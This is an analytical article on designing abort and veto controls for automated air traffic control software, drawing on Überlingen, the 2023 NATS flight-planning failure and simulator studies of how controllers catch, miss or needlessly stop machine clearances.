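When a controller cancels a clearance, the system should block every machine clearance for that flight and that conflict until the controller lifts the block. A rule against repeating only the cancelled clearance would be too narrow. If the controller cancelled a descent to 320, the software could recalculate six seconds later and announce a descent to 310, which would count as a new message and require another veto. Such repetition can be dangerous, as it was on the Boeing 737 MAX, where software kept pushing the nose down against its pilots.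 During the block, the software could still suggest an alternative and wait for approval. When the controller lifts the block, the old descent must not go out automatically.

AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) describes an upset in which an aircraft pitched violently, at 2.3 times the force of gravity, injuring four people in the cabin. US accident investigators then asked for standards that would prevent upsets when pilots move the controls with the autopilot still connected. Pilots are taught that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at a time, but in every case the researchers and investigators studied, pilots had tried to override the autopilot by grabbing the controls. The autopilot rule now prohibits the autopilot from creating a hazard when they do this.

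A controller who sees an airliner about to descend into another will often radio the pilot before looking for a cancel button. So when a controller enters a clearance for a flight, the system should drop any machine clearance still pending for that flight. Where speech recognition is reliable enough, a spoken clearance should have the same effect.

As an exception, Herrmann would let designers allow the system to end an intervention that might lead to danger. This could help if a controller cancels a clearance, gets distracted and leaves two jets converging. But controllers can't rely on a stop that the software can lift by its own judgement, and that judgement may rest on the same bad data as the clearance. If a centre wants an automatic last resort, it should build a separate system with its own published rule. Aircraft already carry such a system, TCAS, but it took the 2002 Überlingen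 collision to make clear that pilots should follow it over a controller's conflicting instructions.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had been at flight level 360 under the control of the Zurich centre. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

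| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both cockpit collision avoidance systems warn of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to flight level 350 |
| 21:34:56 | The cockpit systems instruct the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew is already starting down |
| 21:34:59 | A Tupolev pilot points out the instruction to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
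| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't take in the message |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's system calls for a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that the centre's management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had taken the visual conflict alert out of service, and his screen didn't show this. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by telephone. The Zurich controller's first instruction took almost 8 seconds to speak, and the cockpit systems issued their opposite commands just as he finished. He then repeated his instruction without knowing about those commands.

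Under training objectives from 1997, a pilot who received conflicting commands was already supposed to follow the cockpit system. ICAO (2002), the UN's civil aviation agency, quoted these objectives in a letter to governments the month after the collision. The Tupolev's operating manual also prohibited starting a manoeuvre against the system's advice. But the BFU found the rules as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory. The manual's wording didn't clearly cover this crew, who had begun to descend before the system advised them to climb.

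ICAO was already reviewing its rules after a near collision over Japan in January 2001, in which a crew had also followed a controller rather than the cockpit system. In August 2002 it wrote to governments asking for urgent action, and its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) sets out the changes that followed. Under the amended procedures, applicable from 2003, pilots must follow a resolution advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. The UK CAA publishes the same duty as part of the rules of the air. In 2004, the BFU asked for wording that would also forbid a crew to *maintain* a climb or descent against the advisory, as the Tupolev's crew had done.

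In the best-known disagreement between a controller and an automatic system, at Überlingen, the rule-makers gave priority to the system because the controller may not know it has issued a command, and because its coordinated commands work only if neither crew does the opposite. EUROCONTROL also explained, according to FlightGlobal, that the controller's radar picture is slower and less accurate. Software that proposes clearances minutes ahead from the control centre's own data has none of these advantages, so Überlingen gives no reason to let it overrule a controller.

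An abort control must respect the priority of the cockpit system. While a crew is following an advisory, the controller should still be able to delete unsent machine clearances to that aircraft. But the automated system can hold back new clearances only if it receives notice of the advisory. The BFU recommended that ICAO start work on sending advisories to the ground automatically, and the European ATM Master Plan scheduled their display on controllers' screens between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023. Without that link, the automated system depends on the pilot's report, which at Überlingen came 23 seconds after the advisory and did not get through.

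### A stop path that survives the software

Controllers may most need to stop the software when it has frozen or gone wrong, and a cancel button that is part of the same program may fail at the same moment. The autopilot rule requires manufacturers to assess what happens if the autopilot stays on after a pilot tries to disengage it. If the assessment shows that a second method is necessary, the FAA's guidance calls for considering whether it is independent of the first, whether each pilot can reach it, and whether it could fail without anyone noticing. Pulling a circuit breaker isn't an acceptable second method, and by the same standard, phoning a technician to shut down a server shouldn't count as a controller's back-up.

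A workable design would put a small, separate gate between the software and the data link. Every machine clearance would have to pass through the gate, and the abort control would close it directly, without relying on the software. Under ISO's 1996 edition, if a machine uses a rope as its emergency stop, a broken rope must itself trigger the stop. Similarly, the gate should close if it loses contact with the controller's desk.

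This works in approval mode, or in traffic that people can still follow. In heavier traffic, a cut cable would disconnect the system that keeps the aircraft apart, so the gate would need an automatic back-up like the one in Erzberger's design.

The radio gives the controller another independent way to intervene, but it reaches the pilot, not the software. A spoken "disregard" can counter one clearance, but the software still goes on to send the next. The call also takes several seconds and requires a free frequency.

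Somebody has to test the gate regularly, because a stop that is seldom used can fail unnoticed. A centre could send a dummy clearance through the system at the start of each shift and check that the abort blocks it. If the gate fails during the shift, the system should notify the controller immediately and stop using veto mode. The controller at Zurich kept working, unaware that he had no conflict alert.

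## What happens after an abort

After a successful abort, an aircraft keeps following the last clearance its crew accepted. If the controller cancels the instruction to descend to flight level 320 before the software sends it, both airliners stay at 340 and the conflict remains.

How long the last clearance stays harmless depends on its type. An aircraft cleared to a new level climbs or descends to it and stays there, but an aircraft turned onto a new heading needs another instruction to return to its route. If the software turns an airliner 30 degrees to pass behind another, it plans to send that instruction a few minutes later. If the controller stops the software before then, the airliner keeps flying in the wrong direction at 7.5 miles a minute until somebody turns it back.

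### Who has the flight

When a controller cancels one clearance, it may be unclear whether the controller or the software is now responsible for the flight. If each leaves the conflict to the other, it goes unresolved. The safest rule is probably that the controller takes over both aircraft in the conflict and their labels change at that moment to show it.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has studied how its "digital controller" software should return flights to a person. In what DLR calls a "redelegation", the software returns a flight because it has reached a limit, and it gives the reason. In a "cancel delegation", the human controller takes the flight back at once. An abort is closer to a cancel delegation, but *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, a student report by Diedrich from January 2026, compares several designs that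 mostly concern redelegation. Seven air traffic researchers and one working controller judged the designs from short animations, and some of the researchers didn't complete every part, so the results are only a source of ideas.

Half of the eight participants wanted the software to return both aircraft in a conflict together, and Diedrich recommends this. Participants were less keen on sharing control of one flight, with the controller setting its level and the software its route. That design scored −0.75 for practical quality on a scale from −3 to +3, which counts as neutral but was the lowest score of the eight designs. Some participants thought sharing could reduce workload if the boundaries were clear. Sharing looks like a bad idea after an abort, because the controller's new level and the software's next turn could be dangerous together even if each is safe alone.

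### What the controller needs to see

The controller now needs to know which clearance each crew last accepted, whether any message is still unanswered, and how much time is left to resolve the conflict. The next sector may also be expecting the airliner at flight level 320, and somebody has to correct that.

Diedrich's animations showed how easily a display can get this wrong. In one design, the conflict marking disappeared as soon as the controller took over, although the conflict was still there. The same design had a countdown to the handover, and two participants pointed out that a controller could mistake it for the time left until the conflict. It was also unclear whether the software would keep instructing the aircraft during the countdown.

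In the revised design, the label always shows the other aircraft's callsign and counts down to the closest approach. This is clearer, but the countdown ends too late for an abort, because the aircraft will already have lost separation by then. A countdown to the last moment when a new clearance can still keep them apart would be more useful, even if the software can only estimate it.

### Plans that relied on the cancelled action

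Software that plans for a whole sector will have based other clearances on the descent. Suppose it planned to clear a third airliner to climb to flight level 340 once the second had left that level. With the descent cancelled, the climb would cause a new conflict. If the software hasn't sent the climb clearance yet, it should withdraw it immediately. If the crew already has the clearance, the display has to mark the conflict, because only another clearance can resolve it. Both steps require the software to record which clearances depend on which.

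Recalculating the rest of the plan is harder, because the controller hasn't yet chosen a replacement. If the software replans at once, assuming both airliners will stay at 340, it may have to start again ten seconds later when the controller turns one of them. Each new plan could also bring several announcements, each with its own veto window, while the controller is busy with the conflict.

The software should hold back only the clearances that could affect the two airliners, let the rest continue, and replan after the controller enters the new clearance. Some of the held clearances may be urgent, so the software should show the controller any that can't wait.

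### When the software may have the flight back

Two of Diedrich's participants asked whether the flights would return to the software automatically once the controller had solved the conflict. In a different scenario, where a pilot asks for a new level, participants saw a risk that the controller would deal with the request and forget to return the flight to the software.

After an abort, a prompt to resume automated control would remind a controller who might otherwise forget, without returning the flight to automation automatically. The controller should correct the data and enter the replacement clearance before accepting the prompt.

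### Twenty-four flights and one controller

Cancelling one clearance gives the controller one more problem to solve. Switching the software off gives the controller all of its work at once.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each flight needs 20 seconds of a controller's work every 5 minutes. One controller working without a break can then handle at most 15 flights. If the software has been running a sector with 24 flights and somebody switches it off, those flights need 480 seconds of work in every 300, or 160% of the time available. Every five minutes, another three minutes of work goes undone, and that may include a clearance needed to keep two aircraft apart.

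Even if the neighbouring sectors stop sending new flights immediately, the controller may not catch up before the sector empties. Suppose the 24 flights are evenly spaced and take 12 minutes to cross the sector, so two leave every minute. Ignoring the time the controller needs to take in the traffic at the start, the controller is 81 seconds behind after four and a half minutes, with 15 flights remaining, and catches up after nine minutes. Taking in the traffic at 10 seconds a flight adds four minutes of work, so the last flight would leave before the controller caught up.

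Stopping the automation completely is safe only if the centre has already limited traffic to what its staff can take over, or if something else keeps the aircraft apart in the meantime.

Sorting the flights by urgency helps a little. In one of Diedrich's scenarios, part of the software failed and many flights came back to the controller at once. Of the seven people who ranked the designs, four put the one that numbered the flights by how close each was to a possible conflict first. Participants also wanted to see how old the software's last information was. Ranking the flights helps the controller start with the right one, but the 24 flights still need 480 seconds of work.

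### Making the last clearance safe for longer

Diedrich estimates that returning a conflict to a controller takes about 167 seconds, from the first warning to the completed avoiding manoeuvre. The controller needs only about 16 seconds of that, and the pilot and the aircraft take the rest. The short-term conflict alert is assumed to sound 120 seconds before the conflict, so the software has to start the handover 287 seconds before the conflict, or nearly five minutes, for the manoeuvre to finish before the alert.

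This estimate is probably too optimistic. Diedrich added up times from different studies, many of them averages, and allowed the controller about 3 seconds to react and 2 to decide. In the FAA's 1992 test, controllers took 17.7 seconds on average just to accept a proposal. The estimate also covers only one conflict, and the controller would have to resolve a second one after the first.

The National Research Council panel of 1998 said that the safety consequences of a failure depend on the margin between the time available to recover and the time people need. The panel expected automation to reduce this margin by packing aircraft more densely and by slowing controllers whose skill and awareness had faded. It warned policy makers that a model built on median response times can lead to very different conclusions from one built on the slowest. It also recommended that recovery not depend on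 skills likely to degrade, which is a strong argument against any plan that relies on one person sorting out 24 flights by hand.

ARGOS, the Maastricht project, is meant to gain time in another way. According to a EUROCONTROL description that Diedrich quotes, its solutions are designed to keep traffic safe for a certain period after an unforeseen event, while the controller gets back into the loop. The examples are an aircraft losing its data link and a crew not carrying out a clearance within two minutes.

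The quoted description doesn't give the length of that period. In the invented sector, 12 minutes would be enough for every flight to leave if no new ones arrived. But the software would have to give up some efficient solutions, such as turning one airliner towards another's path and relying on a second message to turn it away. Since EUROCONTROL plans to leave ARGOS unsupervised only in light traffic, the ARGOS design would at least partly meet both conditions for a safe stop.

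### Asking the controller earlier

Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden want to avoid the sudden handover altogether. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, describe a design, since renamed the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, in which the software consults the controller before it runs out of options. It has four steps:

1. The software identifies a problem that it can't settle on its own authority.
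2. It works out whether to ask the controller, when, and in what form.
3. The controller reads the question and answers it.
4. The software carries out a solution based on the answer.

In their example, two aircraft will cross too close together at the same level. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them, SAS123, slightly to the right, but this would take it too near the next sector, and the software isn't allowed to arrange an exception. A left turn needs no permission but makes the flight longer.

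The software asks the controller whether SAS123 may fly 1.7 miles closer to the next sector than the rules allow, and adds that it has found no conflicting traffic there. The controller only has to decide whether to ask the neighbouring controller. If the answer is yes, the software turns the aircraft right, and if it is no, left. If the software asked which way to turn, the controller would have to study the traffic to answer.

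The software waits before prompting the controller, because the problem may disappear by itself, but it must leave the controller time to think. Within that window, it uses eye tracking and the controller's inputs to find a moment when the controller isn't busy. If it finds none, it turns the aircraft left without prompting the controller.

The best feature of this design is that if the controller misses a question, the aircraft only flies a few extra miles. In veto mode, a missed question can let a dangerous clearance through. But this design works only because a safe second plan already exists. Nylin and colleagues limit the concept to non-critical situations and leave the rest to alarms and back-up systems. They developed it with one scripted scenario in a simulator, because the automation it needs doesn't exist yet.

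For an abort, the useful part is the second plan, which a controller who cancels the right turn could accept with one click.

### Stepping down one level at a time

SESAR Joint Undertaking describes a gentler alternative to switching the system off. When a level 4 system is about to leave its predefined scope, it suggests moving back to level 3 or lower, so that the controller takes back only part of the work.

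Dropping the software to approval mode could help in the sector with 24 flights. Suppose checking its proposals takes 10 seconds per flight in every 5 minutes, half as long as doing the work by hand. The 24 flights would then take 240 of the controller's 300 seconds, or 80%, which one person could manage, at least for a while.

This works when the software has detected its own limit and its proposals are still sound. It works badly when the controller has stopped the software for behaving erratically, because the controller would then have to check a stream of suspect proposals. Three of Diedrich's participants had similar doubts about relying on the remaining functions after a partial failure. The system only suggests the step down, so somebody has to decide what the software does if a busy controller doesn't reply.

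### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

Britain has had a large, well-documented return from automatic to manual work. The software that prepares flight plans shut itself down, without anyone aborting it, and people had to take over its job.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its route data included two waypoints coded DVL, one at Devil's Lake in North Dakota and one at Deauville in France. The software confused them and calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut down, as designed, to keep false data from controllers. The back-up ran the same software, received the same flight plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

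NATS, the company that runs the system, then had to enter flight plans by hand. Automatic processing typically handled 700 to 800 plans in a busy hour, while manual entry handled about 60. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, so if all seven were in use, each plan took about seven minutes to enter.

Controllers could keep working because the system always holds four hours of flight data, but that data went out of date as flights changed their routes, levels and speeds. NATS told the review that it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours, however much data it had stored, because staff couldn't enter the changes fast enough. The timeline below draws on the review and NATS's own investigation.

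| Time | What happened | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops | No special limit |
| 11:00 | First restrictions take effect | 360 |
| 12:30 | Restrictions tighten, just before the stored data runs out | 60 |
| 13:00 | Restrictions tighten again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing restarts | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the restrictions | Rising in steps |
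| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restriction | No special limit |

The review found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

The NATS failure was also an easier case than losing software that keeps aircraft apart. Controllers still had radar and radios and did their usual job, and the stored data gave NATS hours to react. The restrictions took almost two and a half hours to arrive, and they applied only to flights that hadn't yet taken off from airports in Europe and neighbouring regions. Aircraft already in the air kept coming, so staff had to prioritise updating the data for those flights. Restrictions like these would come too late for a sector where 24 flights need attention within minutes.

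The traffic limit would therefore have to be in place before the failure, or neighbouring sectors would have to be ready to stop traffic at once. Controllers already have a similar procedure for a complete failure of their ground radios. In Diedrich's summary of the international rules, the controller alerts the neighbouring sectors, which help keep the aircraft apart and hold or reroute flights that haven't entered the affected sector. A centre could prepare the same response for the loss of its control software.

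### Extra staff, and a careful restart

The review panel asked NATS whether more staff could have kept traffic moving. NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the automatic capacity would take about 200 extra staff, on call around the clock for the seven busiest months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. NATS also argued that so much manual entry would cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that the expense wasn't justified, but recommended that NATS look for smaller measures to preserve more capacity during a failure.

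The financial case is more evenly balanced than it looks, because the 2023 failure cost as much as employing the extra staff for seven to nine years. But the risk of errors is a serious objection, and it would be hard to keep 200 people in practice for work they would almost never do.

Extra staff may be more useful in a control sector. If a second controller takes 12 of the 24 flights, each controller is busy 80% of the time. The second controller has to be qualified for that airspace and close enough to start within a minute or two. The two then have to coordinate flights that cross between their halves. A centre that relies on a second controller should include one in its normal staffing whenever the software runs the sector.

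Restarting the system in 2023 was difficult too, because the faulty flight plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. NATS called the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer's engineers found the solution within about half an hour. NATS then isolated the plan, ran a batch of test plans and checked the results before returning to automatic processing. Lifting all the restrictions took another three and a half hours.

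Software that a controller has stopped could repeat its mistake after a restart unless somebody first corrects the data that caused it. The centre could then restart the software in approval mode with a few flights and add more as its proposals prove sound.

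## Whether controllers stop the right actions in time

A good display, a fast abort control and a plan for what follows still leave the decision to the controller, who can get it wrong in three ways:

- *missed stop*: a bad clearance goes out because the controller doesn't object;
- *needless stop*: the controller cancels a good clearance;
- *late stop*: the controller objects to a bad clearance, but only after the commit point.

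Psychologists call accepting incorrect advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse", as does *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Neither term covers responding too late, which matters much more during a countdown than when there is no deadline.

According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, no system in operation makes controllers' decisions for them. The evidence on these errors therefore comes from simulators, and the participants in some of the largest experiments were students.

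### Ten bad clearances in ten thousand

In a hypothetical example, software proposes 10,000 clearances, 10 of which are bad. A controller catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones.

| | Bad clearances | Good clearances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Let through | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

This controller judges 98% of the clearances correctly, yet only one abort in 23 is justified, because good clearances vastly outnumber bad ones. If the software improved and issued fewer bad clearances, an even smaller share of aborts would be justified. With only one bad clearance in 10,000, the same controller would abort about 201 of them, and on average fewer than one of those aborts would be justified.

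Because the automated system is nearly always right, a controller who feels that something is wrong will usually be mistaken, and will learn this from experience. Reluctance to overrule the system is therefore a reasonable habit, but it fails in the few cases for which the abort control exists.

Needless stops also do harm. If each one adds a minute of work, 200 of them add more than three hours. Some may also create danger by leaving less time to resolve a conflict. If more than 4.5% of the needless stops (9 out of 200) led to a situation as dangerous as a bad clearance, the stops overall would do more harm than good. The real share should be far lower when there are minutes to spare, but it might not be in a crowded sector with seconds left.

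Late stops are easy to miscount as catches. Suppose the controller recognises nine of the ten bad clearances but reacts to three of them after the commit point. Four bad clearances then reach a crew, so the catch rate is 60% rather than 90%.

A controller who objects at the slightest doubt will have fewer missed and late stops but more needless ones. To reduce all three kinds of error, the controller has to get better at telling good clearances from bad, or have better information.

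### When a usually reliable aid fails

In the best-known experiments on this problem, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005, *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*) tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight". Under this concept, pilots choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart, and controllers intervene only if separation falls below a set value. The controllers had an aid for dealing with conflicts between aircraft.

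When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less mental work. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and qualified controllers were better at detecting a conflict it got wrong when they worked without it.

A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. According to General Aviation News (2009), a researcher named Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a basic air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the system failed, those who had worked with more automation were less able to detect collisions. Sethumadhavan explained that controllers come to rely too much on the automation and stop taking part in decisions.

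*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured how long 204 students took to step in when air traffic software failed. For one group, the software resolved conflicts by itself, sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the other, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the students had to decide whether to act. Each student worked through three half-hour sessions with 30 conflicts. The software failed on six of these, and the student had to notice and step in.

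The students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed, but the share they eventually resolved did not differ significantly between the groups. In the typical version of the head-on example, a controller has 31 seconds to abort, so a 12-second delay would use up more than a third of that time.

That comparison is rough. The students had to notice something the software had failed to do, while a controller with a veto is told what the software is about to do, which should make the problem easier to find. But the students had a median of only eight aircraft to watch, and the software failed on one conflict in five, so they had good reason to stay alert. Controllers would have much less reason if their software erred once in 1,000 clearances.

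This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Griffiths and colleagues cite an analysis by Onnasch and others of many earlier experiments, which found that as automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take over.

People who rely too much on automated advice may still check it. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would get too close, some unaided and some with advice that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice made them more accurate, and incorrect advice made them slower and less accurate. In the model that best fitted their answers, advice suppresses the response that contradicts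 it. If the same happens with vetoes, announcing a bad clearance would itself slow the controller's objection to it.

### Why controllers reject good solutions

Research on needless stops has concentrated on whether the machine solves a conflict in the way the controller would. *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies*, by Westin, Hilburn and Borst, describes how the European project MUFASA planned to test this. Researchers would record controllers solving conflicts in scenarios of two to three minutes, then show them the same scenarios mirrored or rotated so that they wouldn't recognise them. Each controller would receive an "automated" solution that was really a replay of either their own earlier solution or a colleague's different one, such as a change of level instead of a turn.

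A controller who rejects a replay of their own solution must either distrust the machine or have changed their mind, because the strategy is already familiar. The idea for MUFASA's replays came from a 1987 experiment, which suggested that people may criticize automation more than their own work, even when the "automation" is a disguised replay of that work.

Later work by Westin and others found that whether controllers accepted a machine's solution depended more on how well it matched their own preferences and strategies than on how well the system showed its reasoning (cited in de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024, *Flight-Based Control Allocation*).

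A follow-up project, MAHALO, used machine learning instead of replays. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports on its trials with 36 controllers in two European countries. The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts. They then offered solutions based on that controller's own style, the group's average or a calculated optimum, displayed as a simple line, a diagram, or a diagram with text.

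Controllers responded more positively to solutions that matched their own preferred distance between aircraft. The type of display had no overall effect, but it affected how controllers responded to the different styles of solution. In MAHALO and a related project, ARTIMATION, some participants rejected valid solutions only because they didn't match the participants' own way of deciding.

A fair number of needless stops may come from personal preference. A controller who always leaves 8 miles between crossing aircraft may cancel a solution that leaves 6, although both are legal. Software that learned this preference would probably be stopped needlessly less often. But the controller might also miss more of the stops that are needed, because a bad clearance in the controller's own style looks familiar, and software trained on one person's decisions may copy that person's mistakes. Cocchioni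 and colleagues recommend checking personalised software against performance targets, since imitating an individual can make the whole system perform worse.

They also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do, which seems especially important for a veto. A controller who has already planned to turn one aircraft will naturally want to cancel an announced descent by the other, even if the descent is just as safe as the turn.

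Controllers in the MAHALO trials weren't keen to accept every solution without inspecting it, according to *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an EU summary of the project published by CORDIS. Inspecting solutions could help controllers catch bad clearances, but a short veto window may not give them enough time to do it.

A low number of aborts doesn't prove that the clearances were good either. Westin and colleagues describe ERASMUS, an earlier project in which software changed aircraft speeds too slightly for controllers to notice. It reduced unresolved conflicts by up to 80%, and the controllers weren't bothered by being unaware of the changes. But they couldn't have rejected changes they didn't notice, so their lack of objections doesn't show that they approved of them.

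### The Delft trials

Researchers at Delft University of Technology had controllers decide which flights to give the software, rather than judge single clearances. In the first trial, which de Rooij and colleagues describe, six Maastricht controllers each worked for 90 minutes with 15 to 30 flights in their airspace at a time. The software changed the levels of its flights to keep them apart from each other and bring them to the right exit level. Controllers could take back any flight at any moment, and had to resolve every conflict between a software-controlled flight and one of their own.

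As each flight approached, its colour on the screen suggested whether the controller or the software should take it. The suggestions followed simple rules, such as giving the software all flights that would stay near the same level, or all flights in one half of the airspace. Only one of the six controllers made a serious effort to follow them. The others decided mainly by the type of flight and the traffic around it.

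On average, the controllers left the software in charge for 77% of the flight time, so they weren't rejecting automation. But they gave 51% of the clearances themselves, often by taking over a flight for less than a minute to send it on a shortcut, which the software couldn't do, and then handing it back. A centre that counted each of these interventions as an abort would mistake a missing function for a safety problem.

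More worryingly, all six controllers said they paid less attention to the software's flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. During the trial, an unplanned conflict arose between a software-controlled flight and a manually controlled one. The short-term conflict alert surprised the controller, who explained that the software's flight had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft", the colour used for flights the software controlled.

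This is an example of being out of the loop. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, an analysis of controllers' tasks, de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) suggest that controllers drop delegated flights from their mental picture of the traffic. One surprise in six sessions is too little evidence to estimate how often such surprises would happen, but this one happened with experienced controllers and a fairly light workload.

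The controllers' trust also changed quickly. Before the trial they said they trusted automation in general. After ten minutes of training they distrusted this particular software, but by the end of the session most of their trust had returned. They had seen it perform well only in a simulation without wind or slow pilots, where the developers had programmed it to be "perfect". Controllers can evidently come to trust a system within 90 minutes after seeing it handle easy cases.

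de Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, ran a more realistic second trial with software that could do more and communicated better. It compared allocating flights by traffic stream with allocating them by how much they interacted with other flights. Controllers preferred the second method, which also brought small gains in efficiency. De Rooij concludes that the software needs to be able to issue the same instructions as the controllers and know the same agreements with neighbouring sectors, which would reduce conflicts between its flights and theirs. Those are the conflicts that a controller who has stopped watching the software's flights is most likely to miss.

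### CODA in the simulator

The CODA assistant had its final trial in Madrid in March 2025, with four controllers. They worked with realistic traffic and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. Because of technical constraints, the prototype allocated whole flights instead of individual tasks. It ran either in approval mode or in a mode that transferred flights to the AI automatically and let the controller take them back. A yellow circle marked every flight the AI was handling.

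Bonelli reports better vigilance and situational awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. The controllers thought the system allocated flights logically. Their mental workload didn't change significantly, partly because they were still learning the system and partly because they had to monitor the AI's flights. A summary on CODA's website lists workload among the improvements, but it covers an earlier workshop and a small simulation as well as the Madrid trial.

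These results come from only four participants, so they show little more than that the idea is workable. They don't include how long a controller took to take back control of a flight, or whether anyone stopped a bad action in time.

CODA's veto mode depends on a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. In Madrid, brain-activity sensors reliably measured the present state, and the forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well. The forecasts of stress and vigilance were less accurate, and vigilance matters most here because a controller must be watching to use the veto.

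Other researchers are less confident about such measurements. In *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of 34 articles, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) found that controllers lose vigilance both when they have too little to do and when they have too much, and that current monitoring systems don't reliably distinguish the two. The two cases need opposite responses, so a system that misclassified a bored controller as overloaded would take away more of their work when it should add some.

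### Workload, fatigue and trust

Griffiths and colleagues paused their simulation every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue and trust in the software from 1 to 10. A student whose workload was one point above their own average was 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next conflict the software missed, and one extra point of fatigue made them 1.4 times less likely. This supports the concern about CODA's basic rule, which gives the software more freedom when the controller is busiest.

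Unexpectedly, students were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict when they trusted the software more than usual, perhaps because they had learned which cases it handled well. In an earlier experiment by the same group, higher trust had made people slower to step in. The two results are hard to reconcile, and they make it risky to treat low trust as a safety measure. A controller who distrusts everything will stop actions needlessly. Learning where the software is weak can help controllers focus their checks on the cases it is likely to get wrong.

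### Fading skill

Judging whether a descent is safe takes much of the same thinking as choosing it. Controllers who rarely choose clearances will probably get slower and worse at judging them, which could increase all three errors.

There is little direct evidence. De Rooij and colleagues note that controllers reported losing skill during the COVID-19 pandemic, but this evidence is self-reported, and the cause was low traffic, not automation.

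Aviation's usual example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the automatic flight system handed control back to the pilots. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as a case of skill lost through automation, but the passage it quotes from the accident report attributes the problem to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, a skill the crew couldn't have lost because they had never practised it. Never acquiring a skill may be a more serious risk for air traffic control than losing one, because future controllers may train on automated systems from the start and never build up the experience that today's controllers could fall back on.

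### How long a takeover takes

None of these experiments measured how long a controller takes to notice a bad announcement, recognise what is wrong with it and cancel it. The 12.1 seconds Griffiths and colleagues reported is a difference between two groups of students, so the slower group's total time is 12.1 seconds plus the time the faster group took.

Taking over a whole sector can be compared to an ordinary change of shift. De Rooij and colleagues observed controllers at work in Maastricht and put the handover at no more than one or two minutes, in which the new controller gets a short briefing and forms a first picture of the traffic. These are good conditions, because the outgoing controller knows which flights need attention and has left the traffic in order. A controller taking over from failed software gets no such briefing unless the system provides one.

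A thirty-second veto window may be enough for a controller who is already following the traffic and only has to judge one clearance, but it is much too short for one who first has to work out the traffic situation again. A test in which controllers know that a bad clearance is coming will measure only the easier case.

### What might help

Training is the obvious remedy, but it has the least direct evidence here. The main argument for practising with failures is that real ones are rare. If a controller sees 200 machine clearances in a shift and one in 1,000 is bad, they will meet a bad one about every fifth shift. Inserting one deliberately bad test clearance per shift, which the system would block from reaching an aircraft, would give them about six bad clearances to catch over five shifts instead of one. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray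 pictures of real bags.

But live tests distract from real traffic, and a controller might mistake a genuine error for another test. Practice in a simulator is safer, but it may not be enough on its own. In Griffiths and colleagues' study, students each met six failures, and those with the more automated software were still 12 seconds slower on average.

There is better evidence for keeping some work manual. The students who had to resolve conflicts themselves reacted faster when the software failed, but they also intervened more often between pairs of aircraft that weren't in conflict. Manual work also takes time, which reduces the capacity that automation is supposed to provide.

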